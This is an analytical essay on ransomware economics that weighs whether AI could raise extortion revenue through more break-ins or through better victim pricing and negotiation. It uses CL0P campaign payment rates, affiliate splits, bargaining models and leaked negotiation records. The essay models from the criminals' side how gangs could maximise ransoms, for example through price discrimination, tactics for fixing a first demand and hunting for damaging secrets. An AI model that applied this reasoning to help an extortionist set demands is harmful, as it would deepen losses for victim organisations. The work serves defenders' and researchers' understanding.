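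McArdle also expects gains beyond intrusion. He expects AI to help gangs sort stolen data quickly into valuable collections that they can sell to other criminals, and he thinks this trade will grow alongside extortion during 2027. Such sales would add to criminal income without any victim paying a ransom. GuidePoint Security's *Ransomware Insights from Q2 2026* (2026), from one quarter before the company's warning about attacker effort, had a different emphasis. It describes criminals using AI for reconnaissance, for analysing stolen data and for strengthening negotiations, and the last two uses belong to monetisation.

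### The affiliates' share

Supporters of the intrusion view can also point to how criminals divide the ransom. Palmer (2026), in *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy*, puts the affiliate's usual share at 70% to 80% and The Gentlemen's offer at 90%. Affiliates do the break-ins, so the split could reflect which work the criminals value most. In the payments that Cable and colleagues traced, the affiliate's share also tended to rise with the size of the ransom, which would make sense if hackers who can break into rich companies are hard to find.

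But affiliates often negotiate with the victim too, so in many groups the 80% pays for both the intrusion and the negotiation. The Gentlemen divides the work differently. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) analyses leaked chats in which the administrator, who gets 10%, maintains the software, pays the affiliates and takes part in multimillion-dollar negotiations. In one case the group asked for $250,000 and received $190,000. At the advertised split, the affiliates would have kept $171,000 and the administrator $19,000, though several people often share the affiliates' portion. This split is better evidence for the intrusion view than the usual one, but the administrator also seems to have carried out some of the attacks.

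Competition explains much of the 90% offer. Researchers at Nord Security told Palmer that the founder of The Gentlemen had apparently run one of the top affiliate crews at Qilin, a rival group, before a dispute over an unpaid cut. The founder then used the higher share to lure away former colleagues. Ransomware costs almost nothing to copy, so its suppliers can undercut one another until their share is small, even if break-ins bring in no more than before. An operator who takes 10% instead of 20% also needs twice as much ransom money to earn the same, so the group was betting that the offer would raise total ransoms.

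Brokers supply the first step of many intrusions but receive only a tiny fraction of the ransom money, which further complicates the argument. The large rewards go to the affiliates who can turn that access into a crisis for the victim. Their share suggests that this skill is scarce. If AI could supply more of it, total revenue would rise, but the affiliates' share might fall because their skill would be less rare.

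### More break-ins and less money

The main objection is that more breaches don't necessarily bring in more money. GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, up from 18 a year earlier, but going by its figures, the total its clients paid fell from about $2.2 million to $1.9 million. Only about six clients paid in the later quarter, so a single large ransom would have turned the fall into a rise.

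Supporters of the intrusion view reply that more victims can make up for a low payment rate. If the rate falls from 20% to 15%, a third more victims would keep revenue the same, provided the average settlement doesn't change. Mantas Sabeckis, one of the Nord Security researchers, thinks data theft without encryption is probably a large part of why attack numbers keep rising, because it is faster and lets one group hit many victims at once. But victims have less reason to pay when their data is stolen without being encrypted. According to Coveware, CL0P's mass data thefts became less profitable over successive campaigns.

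Encryption gives extortionists more leverage, since Coveware reports that larger companies have become less willing to pay millions when their systems still work. To encrypt a company's systems, a gang usually needs control of most of its network, and AI could remove much of the labour this takes. In the PaperCut campaign, the attacker went from first access to full control of an American high school's network in seven minutes. If AI agents could do the same at well-defended companies, and reach the backups too, they would raise the number of victims, the payment rate and perhaps the average settlement.

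There is little sign in the cases so far that agents have made it easy to encrypt victims' systems. If they had, gangs should be going back to encryption, but in the third quarter of 2026 Coveware still saw them moving towards extortion with stolen data alone.

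## The view that victims' reasons to pay set the limit

CL0P has carried out several more mass data thefts since the one in 2021, but its victims have become much less willing to pay. Coveware concludes that a gang earns little if its victims gain little by paying, however many organisations it breaks into and however well it bargains.

### Six campaigns by one gang

CL0P typically obtains an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's maker, usually in a program that companies use to store or send files. It copies data from as many of the program's users as it can before anyone notices, then sends each a demand. It doesn't encrypt anything, and often it never enters the victim's own network.

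The campaigns come close to a natural experiment, because the same gang used the same method and broke in successfully every time, while the victims' response changed. The payment rates for the first five campaigns come from Coveware. *The long tail of Clop’s PTC hack is just beginning to emerge* (Kapko, 2026) gives the number of Oracle victims as dozens. Hinton reports GuidePoint's figures for the sixth campaign, which exploited a flaw in Windchill, a program that manufacturers use to manage product designs. The last column is the number of organisations multiplied by the share that paid.

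| Campaign | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied number of payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | Over 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100 to 150 | About 20% | 20 to 30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000 to 3,000 | About 2.5% | 50 to 75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None in Coveware's cases | Unknown |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Dozens | Very low | Unknown |
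| Windchill, 2026 | About 71 named | None confirmed | Unknown |

The falling payment rate did not hurt CL0P at first. MOVEit victims were about an eighth as likely to pay as GoAnywhere victims, but there were about twenty times as many of them, so the number of payers probably doubled. CL0P also raised its demands sharply. Coveware's *Ransom Monetization Rates Fall to Record Low* (2023), published during the campaign, estimated that the campaign might earn $75 million to $100 million from "a small handful" of victims. Fifty payers is more than a small handful, so these estimates are rough. Still, MOVEit supports the intrusion view, because CL0P made up for victims' reluctance to pay by breaking into so many of them.

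The later campaigns seem to have earned far less. According to Coveware, this was partly because many MOVEit victims could work out for themselves what CL0P had taken, and the data from Cleo was not very sensitive. The Oracle campaign is the most informative of the six because neither explanation fits it. Most of its victims could not reconstruct what they had lost, and the files were often commercially sensitive. Many victims paid under such conditions in 2021, but few even replied in 2025. Coveware concludes that companies and their lawyers had learned how little they gain by paying.

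Higher demands may also have deterred some victims. But a company that finds the price too high can offer less, and few Oracle victims opened a negotiation. Some may have been afraid to. Coveware warns that gangs increasingly harass victims who engage with them, including by swatting, which is making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home.

Coveware's figures cover only cases it handled, and victims who ignore a demand or quietly pay it may never call a negotiator. A small sample with no payers is also weak evidence that no one pays. If Coveware handled 30 Cleo cases and the true payment rate was still 2.5%, there was a 47% chance that none would pay. The company sells incident response services, so it benefits when victims believe that expert advice will save them from a useless payment. GuidePoint's Windchill figures are a partial check, though GuidePoint also sells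 such services. But gangs' leak sites often omit victims who paid, so most of the 71 named companies had not paid.

CL0P's behaviour suggests that its income has not fallen to zero. The Accellion exploit reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars, and a gang that had earned nothing from two campaigns would have little reason to prepare another. But a single payment of the size CL0P received from MOVEit victims would cover that cost, so the gang can keep operating even if almost nobody pays.

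Since MOVEit, the payment rate seems to have collapsed without a matching rise in the number of victims. Supporters of the intrusion view can accept a low rate only if the number of victims grows enough to make up for it. If AI made mass data theft more common, it would multiply a small income and might reduce the payment rate further. Coveware already sees companies growing tired of these thefts, because criminals often steal the same customer data more than once in a year.

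### What a payment for silence buys

Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) uses LockBit as an example of how little a promise to delete data can be worth. Many advisers used to recommend paying LockBit because they thought the group had a strong financial reason to keep its word. Its promises looked reliable because victims who paid rarely saw their files published. But when law enforcement agencies took down the group in February 2024, they found that it still had data it had promised to delete.

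Even a gang that intends to keep its promise may fail to. In June 2026 a new group, Icarus, stole customer records through Klue, a company whose software tracks its clients' competitors. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a different criminal group turned out to have the victims' names and samples of the data. In September another gang, ShinyHunters, defaced CL0P's leak site and claimed to have stolen private keys and server data (Palmer, 2026, *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop*). Nobody has confirmed that ShinyHunters obtained files belonging to CL0P's victims, but experts warn that a leak could endanger those victims (Kobie, 2026, *‘Cyber criminal groups suffer from the same security weaknesses they routinely exploit’*).

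The payment itself can also embarrass a victim if it becomes public. Coveware points out that leaked chats from the Silent Ransom Group identified several victims that had paid to keep an incident quiet.

Disclosure laws further reduce what the gang has to sell. According to GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026), an American bank must tell its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a notifiable incident has occurred, and a publicly traded bank must also disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material. Negotiations can easily last longer than that, so by the time the two sides agree on a price, the gang may be able to keep the files private but not the theft. Coveware adds that paying does little to prevent lawsuits.

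An invented example shows how these problems limit the price. Suppose a theft will cost a firm $3 million if the files are published and $2.4 million, for lawyers, notices and lawsuits, if they aren't. Keeping them private is worth at most $600,000 to the firm. If the firm sees a 50% chance that payment will keep the files private, it should pay no more than $300,000. A more skilful negotiator can push the price towards $300,000 but not beyond it. A gang that reads the files more carefully might find a secret whose publication would cost the firm another $1.4 million, which would raise the limit to $1 million. But if the firm then lost trust in the gang and saw only a 10% chance that payment would work, the limit would drop to $200,000 despite the secret.

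Krebs on Security (2026) reports that some victims of the group Scattered Lapsus ShinyHunters may be paying as much to stop attacks on their executives and families as to contain the stolen data. Victims can at least see whether the harassment stops. But an expert on the group warned that any reply beyond a refusal to pay encourages more harassment.

### Paying for a key

A gang selling a decryption key can prove the key works by unlocking a few sample files before the victim pays, and it can't take the key back afterwards. The key also ends a loss that grows every day the systems are down, whereas the gang's silence only prevents a harm that may never happen.

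In its 2023 report, Coveware compared five kinds of extortion by multiplying the chance of payment by the likely amount. Encryption ranked highest, though it also required the most work from the criminals, and data theft alone ranked in the middle.

Mass break-ins can therefore still pay well when encryption follows. Akira, a ransomware group, used a flaw in SonicWall devices, which companies use for remote access, to steal login details from many organisations. It kept using them well into 2025, even where the owners had since fixed the flaw. Using data from the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, GuidePoint counted 78 payments to Akira worth over $42 million in the first half of 2025. A year later, without a comparable flaw to exploit, the group received 39 payments worth $8.7 million. GuidePoint concludes that access determines how much ransom money groups collect in the short term, which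 is close to the intrusion view.

Qilin, another group that encrypts systems, had the opposite experience. It listed 326 victims in the first half of 2025 and 659 in the first half of 2026, but the payments GuidePoint could identify fell from 65 to 43. GuidePoint suggests that many of the later attacks did too little damage to make victims pay. In its experience, victims pay when attackers have destroyed their backups and left them no other way to recover. If AI helped groups encrypt many more victims' systems without destroying the backups, few of those additional victims would therefore pay.

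GuidePoint nevertheless thinks that encryption raises gangs' costs and their risk of detection without giving them much more leverage, particularly against organisations with good backups. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered an attack, found encryption rising, which gives some support to Coveware's prediction that gangs will return to it. GuidePoint and Coveware could both be right about different victims, depending on how good the victims' backups are.

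### Would better tailoring have helped?

CL0P's record is weaker evidence against the pricing view than against the intrusion view. A gang with hundreds or thousands of victims at once is unlikely to have read all their files, so its threats were probably too vague to frighten anyone. Models could read the files cheaply and make the threats more specific. But the victims might still have refused to pay, no matter what the gang had found.

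Coveware's other cases suggest that whether victims pay depends partly on something about the victim or the threat. In the second quarter of 2026, 15% of its clients facing data-only extortion paid. That was a historic low, but well above the rate CL0P seems to have achieved since MOVEit, even though no gang can prove that it has deleted data.

The kind of data stolen is probably part of the reason. Payments that GuidePoint traced to ShinyHunters in 2026 averaged about $600,000, but it could not confirm any from the Windchill campaign. In that campaign, CL0P took mostly engineering files and product specifications, which GuidePoint says create less regulatory pressure to pay than customers' personal data. The FBI's *Silent Ransom Group Impersonating IT Personnel through Social Engineering* (2026) says the Silent Ransom Group has consistently targeted US law firms. The group has obtained some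 very large payments. Coveware by Veeam attributed a jump in payments in the second quarter of 2025 to larger organisations paying after data theft alone.

These payments are the best evidence against the view that victims' reasons to pay leave little room for gain. A law firm depends on its clients' trust, so it may pay a great deal for even a doubtful promise of silence. But a gang doesn't need a language model to know that law firms hold secrets. It can choose its victims by profession before breaking in, so the large payments do not show that reading the files brought in more money.

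A model would be more useful after a mass theft, when it could pick out the few victims with the most to lose. CL0P may already do some sorting, with or without AI. Antipov (2026), in *Список чертежей в простом .txt*, reports that the gang sorted stolen files on the hacked servers during the Windchill campaign. If it did, GuidePoint has not yet been able to confirm any resulting payment. However, a list of technical drawings reveals little about what a company fears, so this is a poor test of tailoring.

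Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) found that gangs that target only enterprises above a certain size or apparent wealth demand larger ransoms, but spend much more on each attack and are paid less often. This is evidence against choosing victims by what they can afford. It bears less on the pricing view's proposal to find out what each victim would pay to hide.

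The Oracle campaign bears more directly on the pricing view, because few victims replied even though the files were sensitive. An AI negotiator would have had hardly anyone to bargain with. A model that read the files could have helped the extortionists only by making the first demand alarming enough to get a reply, and companies that had already decided never to pay for silence might have ignored even that demand.

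## How much better pricing and bargaining could add in theory

Even when victims bargain, a gang can't get more from any of them than that victim is willing to pay. Better pricing can therefore add at most the difference between the total its victims are willing to pay and what the gang already earns. Economic models give a rough idea of that difference.

### Three kinds of price discrimination

*Economic Analysis of Ransomware* applies economists' three kinds of price discrimination to extortion. The most ambitious is individual pricing (first-degree), in which the gang asks each victim for just under the most that victim would pay. In menu pricing (second-degree), the gang offers everyone the same options and lets them choose, for example $100 for text documents, $200 for documents and photographs, and $300 for everything. In group pricing (third-degree), the gang sorts victims by something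 it can observe, such as their size, and sets one price for each group.

Menu pricing requires no knowledge of individual victims, but Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright (2020), in *An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences*, knew of no ransomware that used it. They did find early forms of group pricing in two strains. Shade's operators spied on victims' finances before setting the ransom, and GandCrab's demand depended on the types of files and the size of the database on the machine. They thought individual pricing was "a long way off". A language model that reads every victim's files could make individual pricing possible sooner, though gangs can already do group pricing without one.

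### Ten victims

Suppose a gang has ten victims. One would pay at most $100,000, another $200,000, and so on up to $1 million, so their limits add up to $5.5 million. If the gang asks everyone for the same sum, the most it can earn is $3 million, for example by asking for $500,000, which six victims would pay.

Suppose it sorts the victims into three size bands, with limits of $100,000 to $300,000, $400,000 to $600,000, and $700,000 to $1 million. In the lowest band, it does best to ask for $200,000, even though the victim with the $100,000 limit won't pay. In the other two bands, it does best to ask for the lowest limit, and everyone pays.

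| Pricing | Demands | Victims who pay | Average settlement | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price | $500,000 | 6 | $500,000 | $3.0m |
| Three size bands | $200,000, $400,000 or $700,000 | 9 | $489,000 | $4.4m |
| Individual prices | $100,000 to $1m | 10 | $550,000 | $5.5m |

Pricing each victim perfectly earns $2.5 million more than charging a single price, and the three rough bands already capture $1.4 million of that, or 56%. A gang that uses the bands can therefore raise its revenue by at most 25% through better pricing, however much it learns about its victims. It would gain as much by extorting 25% more victims of the same kind.

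Of that $2.5 million, $1.5 million comes from victims who would have paid the single price and now pay more, and $1.0 million comes from the four who would have refused it. The payment rate rises from 60% to 100%, but the average settlement rises by only 10% because those four have the lowest limits. If AI were already improving gangs' pricing in this way, we would expect more victims to pay, but the average ransom might hardly change.

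### When the estimates are wrong

No gang knows its victims' limits exactly. Suppose each estimate is equally likely to be 20% too high or 20% too low. If the gang demands its estimate, half the victims refuse and the rest pay 80% of their limit. It earns $2.2 million on average, less than if it charged every victim the same price.

A cautious gang would divide each estimate by 1.2, so that nobody refuses. Half the victims would then pay their full limit and half would pay two thirds of it, for an average of $4.58 million. In general, with an error of e in either direction, a gang that allows for it in this way earns:

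Revenue = $5.5 million / (1 + e)

With a 10% error, that is $5.0 million. With a 25% error, it is $4.4 million, the same as the three bands earn.

This comparison overstates what the gang would earn from price bands, because it assumes that the gang puts every victim in the right band. If it sorted victims using estimates with the same 20% error and kept the three prices, it would earn about $3.7 million, so cautious individual pricing would add 24%. The gain therefore depends on how much more the gang can learn about a victim's limit from the stolen files than from public figures such as turnover. Turnover indicates what a company could afford, but two companies with the same turnover may have very different backups and secrets.

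### What a survey of file owners suggests

Real limits are unlikely to be evenly spaced, as these ten are. For their 2017 paper, the researchers asked 149 people at the University of Kent, with an average age of 24, how much they would pay at most to recover the files on their own computers and how much compensation they would want for losing them. People usually name a higher sum for compensation, and the researchers thought that sum was closer to the files' true value.

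To find the best single price, they used a standard rule for monopolies:

(price − cost of handling a payment) / price = 1 / elasticity

The elasticity is the percentage of payers a gang loses when it raises the ransom by 1%. If handling costs are close to zero, the most profitable ransom is the one at which a 1% increase loses 1% of the payers. In one of the paper's examples, a gang raises its ransom from $300 to $350. If the share of victims who pay falls from 40% to 35%, revenue per 100 victims rises from $12,000 to $12,250. If the share falls to 30%, revenue drops to $10,500.

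In the survey, the most profitable single price was about £950. Only around 10% of people would have paid it, but it would have brought in an average of £99 per victim. Over 40% would have paid £150, but that price would have brought in only about £60 per victim. Because a profitable price can have a low payment rate, the falling rates in Coveware's cases may not mean that the business is failing.

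Hernandez-Castro and colleagues then supposed that a gang could tell who valued their files at more than £500. Charging that group £950 brings in £16,150 from 17 people. Charging everyone else £100 adds £5,700 from 57 people, so using two prices raises revenue by about a third. Most of the revenue still comes from the people willing to pay the most, who are a fifth of the sample.

Individual pricing could in principle earn far more. The average compensation people wanted was £719, about seven times the £99 from a single price. But the median was only £100 and the standard deviation was £4,178, so a few very large answers must account for much of that average. Someone who would want £50,000 for lost files may also not have £50,000 to pay for them. The survey covers individuals, so it is weak evidence of how much companies would pay. If victims' limits are similarly skewed, and the few with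 very high limits look just like the rest from outside, finding those few is worth more than pricing everyone else correctly.

### Bargaining with someone who may walk away

So far the gang has named a price and the victim has paid it or refused. In reality, a victim can make a counteroffer, at the risk that the gang breaks off the talks. The economist Reinhard Selten analysed this problem for kidnappings in 1977, and Ryan, Fokker and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation*, adapted the analysis to ransomware. Their model has five main quantities:

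- v is what the encrypted files are worth to the victim
- q is the chance that the gang's key will work
- D is the gang's demand
- C is the victim's counteroffer
- t is the gang's toughness, its tendency to break off when an offer is low

They assume the gang accepts an offer with probability (C / D)^t, where C is the victim's offer, D is the gang's demand and t is the gang's toughness. If the victim offers half the demand, a gang with a toughness of 1 accepts half the time, and one with a toughness of 4.68 accepts about 4% of the time.

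A victim that buys the key gains qv − C on average, compared with losing the files. Its expected gain from making an offer is therefore:

(C / D)^t × (qv − C)

Raising the offer makes acceptance more likely but leaves less to gain. A 1% increase in C raises the chance of acceptance by about t%, and reduces the remaining gain by C / (qv − C) per cent. The best offer is where these two effects are equal, so C / (qv − C) = t. Solving for C gives:

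C = qv × t / (1 + t)

This sum doesn't depend on the demand D. Asking for more doesn't make the victim offer more, and it raises the risk that the talks collapse. A gang that knew v would therefore demand exactly this sum, and the victim would pay at once. The gang gets half of what the key is worth to the victim with a toughness of 1, and 90% with a toughness of 9.

This result depends heavily on how the model describes anger. In Selten's version, the kidnapper kills the hostage with probability s × (1 − C / D), where C is the family's offer, D is the demand and s lies between 0 and 1, so even an insulting offer doesn't always lead to a killing. The highest demand the family would then meet in full is s / (1 + s) of what the hostage's life is worth to them, which is never more than half. Ryan and colleagues dropped that limit on anger because a criminal has less reason to hold back from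 abandoning a negotiation than from killing someone. Their gang can get nearly the full value if it is tough enough. But being tough means being willing to lose payments, and using AI to write better messages doesn't make a gang more willing to lose them.

### What better information is worth in that model

Gangs have to guess v, and they lose more by guessing too high than too low. If a gang with a toughness of 4.68 guesses 20% too low, it loses 20% of its revenue. If it guesses 20% too high, the victim makes a counteroffer, the gang often breaks off negotiations, and it loses 57% of its revenue on average. Tougher gangs lose more from overestimating v, which is why moderate toughness is best in the model.

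In Ryan and colleagues' model, the gang can spend money on better estimates. The table builds on their results and gives all sums as percentages of what the files are worth to the victim. Revenue is their profit figure plus what the gang spends on estimates and on making its key reliable. The last two rows extend the model to estimates that cost nothing.

| Spending on estimates | Typical error | Revenue | Profit |
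|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2% | 28% | 42.6% | 28.3% |
| 10.4% (the best level) | 16% | 49.9% | 30.4% |
| 20.8% | 9% | 56.6% | 26.7% |
| Nothing, with the same 16% error | 16% | 49.9% | 40.8% |
| Nothing, with no error | 0% | 67.5% | 58.4% |

If a language model only matched the accuracy of the people who now study victims, the gang's profit would rise by a third because the work would cost less, but its revenue would not change. A perfect estimate of what each victim would pay would raise revenue by 35%. These figures depend on an assumed link between spending and accuracy that nobody has measured in real gangs, but they illustrate the difference between cutting the cost of reading files and reading them more accurately.

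### Patience

In this game the victim makes a single offer. When the two sides can keep exchanging offers, the result depends on what each of them loses by waiting. *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* uses a classic result by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Let g be the share of a payment's worth that is left to the gang after one round of delay, and w the share of the key's worth that is left to the victim. If both sides know the victim's limit and handling costs are negligible, the gang gets this share of it:

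(1 − w) / (1 − g × w)

If the gang loses 1% from each round of delay and the victim loses 10%, the gang gets 92% of the limit. If each loses 1%, the gang gets about half, and if the gang loses 10% and the victim 1%, the gang gets 9%. According to the paper, gangs are likely to be much more patient than victims, because they have other cases running while the victim can't work, so a victim gains almost nothing by bargaining. In that case, gangs would already be charging close to the limits they know, and a more eloquent negotiator could add little.

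*Ransomware Negotiation* reaches a more even split, because in its model delay reduces what the gang has to sell. A key is worth only the losses it can still prevent. Suppose that an attack will cost a victim $100,000 a day for ten days, that each offer takes a day, and that the gang makes the offers on odd days. The gang would accept almost any sum. The outcome follows from working backwards:

- On day 9, only $100,000 of losses remain to be prevented after that day, so the gang can demand $100,000.
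- On day 8, the victim offers the same $100,000, and the gang accepts because waiting would bring it nothing more.
- On day 7, the gang can demand $200,000, because refusing would cost the victim another day's losses and then a ransom of $100,000.
- By the same reasoning, it can demand $300,000 on day 5, $400,000 on day 3 and $500,000 on day 1.

The victim pays $500,000 on day 1, half of the total loss it faced. The split is even because the two sides take turns making offers, and whichever side is making the offer keeps the savings from ending the talks a day sooner.

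The paper has a simpler formula for attacks whose harm doesn't grow with time. If both sides know each other's limits and are equally patient, they settle halfway between the most the victim would pay and the least the gang would accept. A gang that learns the victim's limit is $100,000 higher than it thought therefore gains only $50,000. The victim also gains from knowing how low the gang will go, which professional negotiators who have dealt with the gang before can often estimate. The gang would keep the full $100,000 if it made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, but experiments have found that people often reject offers they consider unfair, even when they lose money by doing so.

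When neither side knows the other's limit, haggling takes time, and the victim's losses grow. *Ransomware Negotiation* proposes that both sides enter their limits into an encrypted program, which calculates a price in about a twentieth of a second without revealing either limit. Under the paper's assumptions, neither side gains on average by entering a false limit, and the expected payment is half of what the key is worth to the victim at that point. However, the rules sometimes require the gang to hand over the key for nothing. A gang that expects to get more than half of that value by haggling has little reason to agree to these rules.

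### Discounts can replace information

A gang can learn something about a victim's limit by lowering its price and seeing when the victim pays. Suppose it asks all ten victims in the earlier example for $700,000, then lowers the price to $400,000 and finally to $200,000. If each victim pays as soon as it can afford to, the gang earns $4.4 million, the same as with the three bands, without knowing anything about any individual victim beforehand.

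But victims may expect the discounts. If they lose nothing by waiting, they all wait until the price falls to $200,000. Nine of them then pay, and the gang earns $1.8 million instead of the $3.0 million it would earn from a fixed price. Economists call this problem the Coase conjecture. Because of it, *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* advises that gangs would earn most by building a reputation for never negotiating. It also argues that encrypted files lose their value quickly for every victim, so a gang can't tell victims apart by how long they wait.

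*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) argues that the conjecture doesn't hold for ransomware, because gangs lack information about their victims and victims are short of time, so gangs can profit from lowering the price in steps. This seems more realistic for companies. A factory that loses money every hour can't wait for the best discount, while a firm with working backups can, and by waiting it reveals that it won't pay much.

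If haggling already sorts victims this way, having a model read their files adds less. Haggling can't fully replace reading the files, because it takes time and some victims break off talks. A gang that opens with too low a demand also can't discover this by offering discounts. The files are therefore most useful before the gang names its first sum.

### When neither side knows what the data are worth

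The models discussed so far mostly concern encrypted files, whose value the victim knows. *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware* (Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2023) points out that stolen data create uncertainty on both sides. Victims often don't know whether the gang copied anything, because their monitoring was faulty or the gang deleted the logs. The gang knows whether it has the data but may not know how sensitive they are, since there may be millions of files in a foreign language. A language model could help the gang work that out.

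In their model, the gang has encrypted the victim's systems and may also have stolen data. It makes a single demand, and it can send proof of the theft, such as a list of files. A gang without the data can fake the proof, but at a higher cost. One of their examples, with each unit taken as $100,000, has these values:

- restoring the systems without a key costs the victim $300,000
- paying the ransom brings legal and other costs of $100,000
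- publication would cost a victim $400,000 if its data are sensitive and $200,000 if they aren't
- there is a 50% chance that the gang really has the data

A victim that is sure nothing was stolen would pay at most $200,000, which is $300,000 minus the $100,000 that paying costs apart from the ransom. A victim that believes its data were stolen would pay up to $600,000 if the data are sensitive and up to $400,000 if not. If the gang can't tell which kind of victim it has, it must choose between demanding $400,000, which is less than some would pay, and $600,000, which others will refuse.

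The gang loses most from not knowing which victims have sensitive data when two thirds of them do. In that case it earns $295,000 per victim on average, after the cost of sending proof. If it knew, it would earn $362,000, or 23% more.

Those figures assume that faking proof costs $600,000, so only gangs with real data send proof, and victims believe it. If faking it costs $90,000, gangs without data send proof too, and a victim that receives it thinks there is only a 50% chance that its data were stolen. The table shows the gang's average income per victim in each case.

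| | Gang can't judge the data | Gang can judge the data |
|---|---|---|
| Victims believe the proof | $295,000 | $362,000 |
| Victims can't rely on the proof | $250,000 | $317,000 |

Judging the data is worth about $67,000 per victim in both rows. Victims' doubt about whether their data was stolen costs the gang $45,000, two thirds of that gain. Meurs and colleagues report that when an earlier version of the game was fitted to data on real attacks, the most likely outcome was that gangs claim to have stolen data whether or not they have. Language models could reduce victims' doubt by describing genuine files convincingly, or increase it by inventing plausible ones. If fakes became easy to make and common, gangs as a whole would earn less.

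### When distrust makes the information worthless

The model assumes that a gang keeps the data private once the victim has paid, but victims have good reason to doubt this. The effect of that doubt is clearest in data-only extortion. If the victims are the same two kinds as before, two thirds of them with sensitive data, and all know that the gang has their files, the largest ransom a victim would pay is the harm from publication times the chance that payment prevents it, minus the $100,000 that paying costs on top of the ransom.

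| Chance that payment keeps the data private | Limit, sensitive data | Limit, other data | Revenue per victim if the gang can't tell them apart | Revenue per victim if it can |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $233,000 |
| 75% | $200,000 | $50,000 | $133,000 | $150,000 |
| 50% | $100,000 | $0 | $67,000 | $67,000 |
| 25% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With complete trust, being able to tell the victims apart raises the gang's revenue by 17%. At 75% trust, it adds 13%. At 50%, it adds nothing, because only victims with sensitive data would pay and the gang can ask everyone for $100,000. Ignoring victims without sensitive data would still save the gang some time. At 25%, nobody pays, however well the gang understands the files.

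Distrust eliminates the gain from pricing ordinary secrets accurately, but a gang that finds a much more damaging secret could still collect a large payment. If publication would cost a victim $2 million, the victim would pay up to $400,000 even if payment had only a 25% chance of working.

### Assumptions that make the gain large or small

Better pricing could raise revenue substantially if gangs now know little about their victims, if similar-looking companies differ widely in the most they would pay, and if their files reveal those limits accurately. Replacing a single price with perfect individual prices adds 83% to revenue in the ten-victim example, and it could add several times the original revenue if a few victims would pay far more than the rest. The gang must also be able to insist on its price, and victims must believe that paying will work.

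Better pricing adds little if gangs already sort victims correctly by size. In the example, it could then add at most 25%, and a 20% error in the estimates reduces that to 4%. If the two sides split the difference, a gang that discovers a victim's limit is higher gains only half of the increase.

The assumptions behind a small gain seem more accurate for most large companies, because their size is public and they can hire negotiators who know the gang. The large gain is more plausible for companies with serious secrets that can't be inferred from their public accounts. Even a 25% gain from pricing would be modest compared with the possible growth in the number of victims, given that Beazley's count of reported incidents rose 38% in a single quarter.

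All these ceilings assume that the threat stays the same. If a model helped a gang find a threat that raised every victim's limit by 20%, revenue would rise by 20% even if the gang still charged everyone the same price. So the best theoretical argument for the pricing view is that AI could find more damaging secrets, rather than calculate or negotiate a better price for the ones gangs already find.

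## What leaked negotiations show about how gangs set prices

The upper limits in those models depend on how well gangs already judge what their victims would pay. Records of real negotiations, most of them leaked, give a rough idea of this. The oldest records are the best baseline because they date from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

### Two gangs from 2019 to 2021

The largest collection comes from *“We wait, because we know you.” Inside the ransomware negotiation economics* by Hack and Wu (2021), two analysts at the security firm Fox-IT. It covers 681 negotiations by one ransomware gang in 2019 and 30 by another in late 2020 and early 2021. Hack and Wu don't name the gangs or explain how they got the records, so outsiders can't check them.

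Of the first gang's 681 victims, 116 paid (17%), at an average of about $401,000. The second gang went after large, profitable companies. Only 15 of its 105 victims paid (14%), but the average payment was $2.4 million. The second gang therefore earned about $342,000 per victim, five times as much as the first. Ransoms rose everywhere between the two periods, but the second gang's choice of bigger victims probably explains much of the difference.

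Hack and Wu conclude that the first gang knew how much each victim would pay before the talks began, because the payments followed the victims' revenue. Among the 32 paying companies whose revenue Hack and Wu knew, the median payment was 0.22% of annual revenue for companies with at least $100 million in revenue and 1.06% for smaller ones.

Their figures support a weaker conclusion. In a line fitted to the logarithms of the 32 payments and revenues, a company with 100 times the revenue paid about ten times as much, and revenue accounts for only about 39% of the variation in log payments. Two companies with revenues of $56 million paid $385,000 and $728,000, and three with revenues of $7 million paid $67,000, $87,000 and $369,000. The gang may have correctly judged that some of these victims had worse backups or more to hide, or it may have been guessing. Another 565 victims paid nothing,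 and a gang that knew what they would pay could have collected something from at least a few of them.

Individual cases look more like guesswork. Two companies that each faced a demand of $1 million paid $350,000 and $150,000. One victim talked its attackers down from $12 million to $1.5 million, while another asked for a lower price and still paid $1.95 million of the original $2 million. When a third victim asked the second gang how it had set its price of $13 million, the gang said it used mathematical algorithms that accounted for each client's finances. It later told the victim to multiply a $350,000 offer by ten, then accepted $500,000, less than 4% of its first demand.

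A gang that gives a large discount may have misjudged its victim, or it may have opened high on purpose, planning to come down until the victim agreed. But Hack and Wu found that pleas of poverty were among victims' most effective tactics, and a gang that knew how much its victims could pay would have less reason to give way to such pleas.

The negotiations also cast doubt on the assumption that gangs are far more patient than their victims. The second gang almost always extended its deadline when talks were still under way, and several times it gave a large discount for quick payment. Hack and Wu attribute this to gangs wanting to close the deal and move on to the next target. If gangs are impatient because they have too few negotiators, an AI negotiator might let them hold out for more. It would help them less if they simply wanted their money soon.

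The second gang's biggest payment came from a Fortune 500 company. The gang knew the company's revenue, but it justified its demand of $28.75 million by estimating how many hours of labour it would take to rebuild the encrypted servers. Hack and Wu suspect that people who can hack a company often can't analyse complex financial statements. The company paid $14.4 million, about 0.08% of its revenue. Larger companies in the first gang's records also paid a smaller share of their revenue, so the second gang didn't necessarily undercharge. But if Hack and Wu are right, a model could help gangs with the financial analysis.

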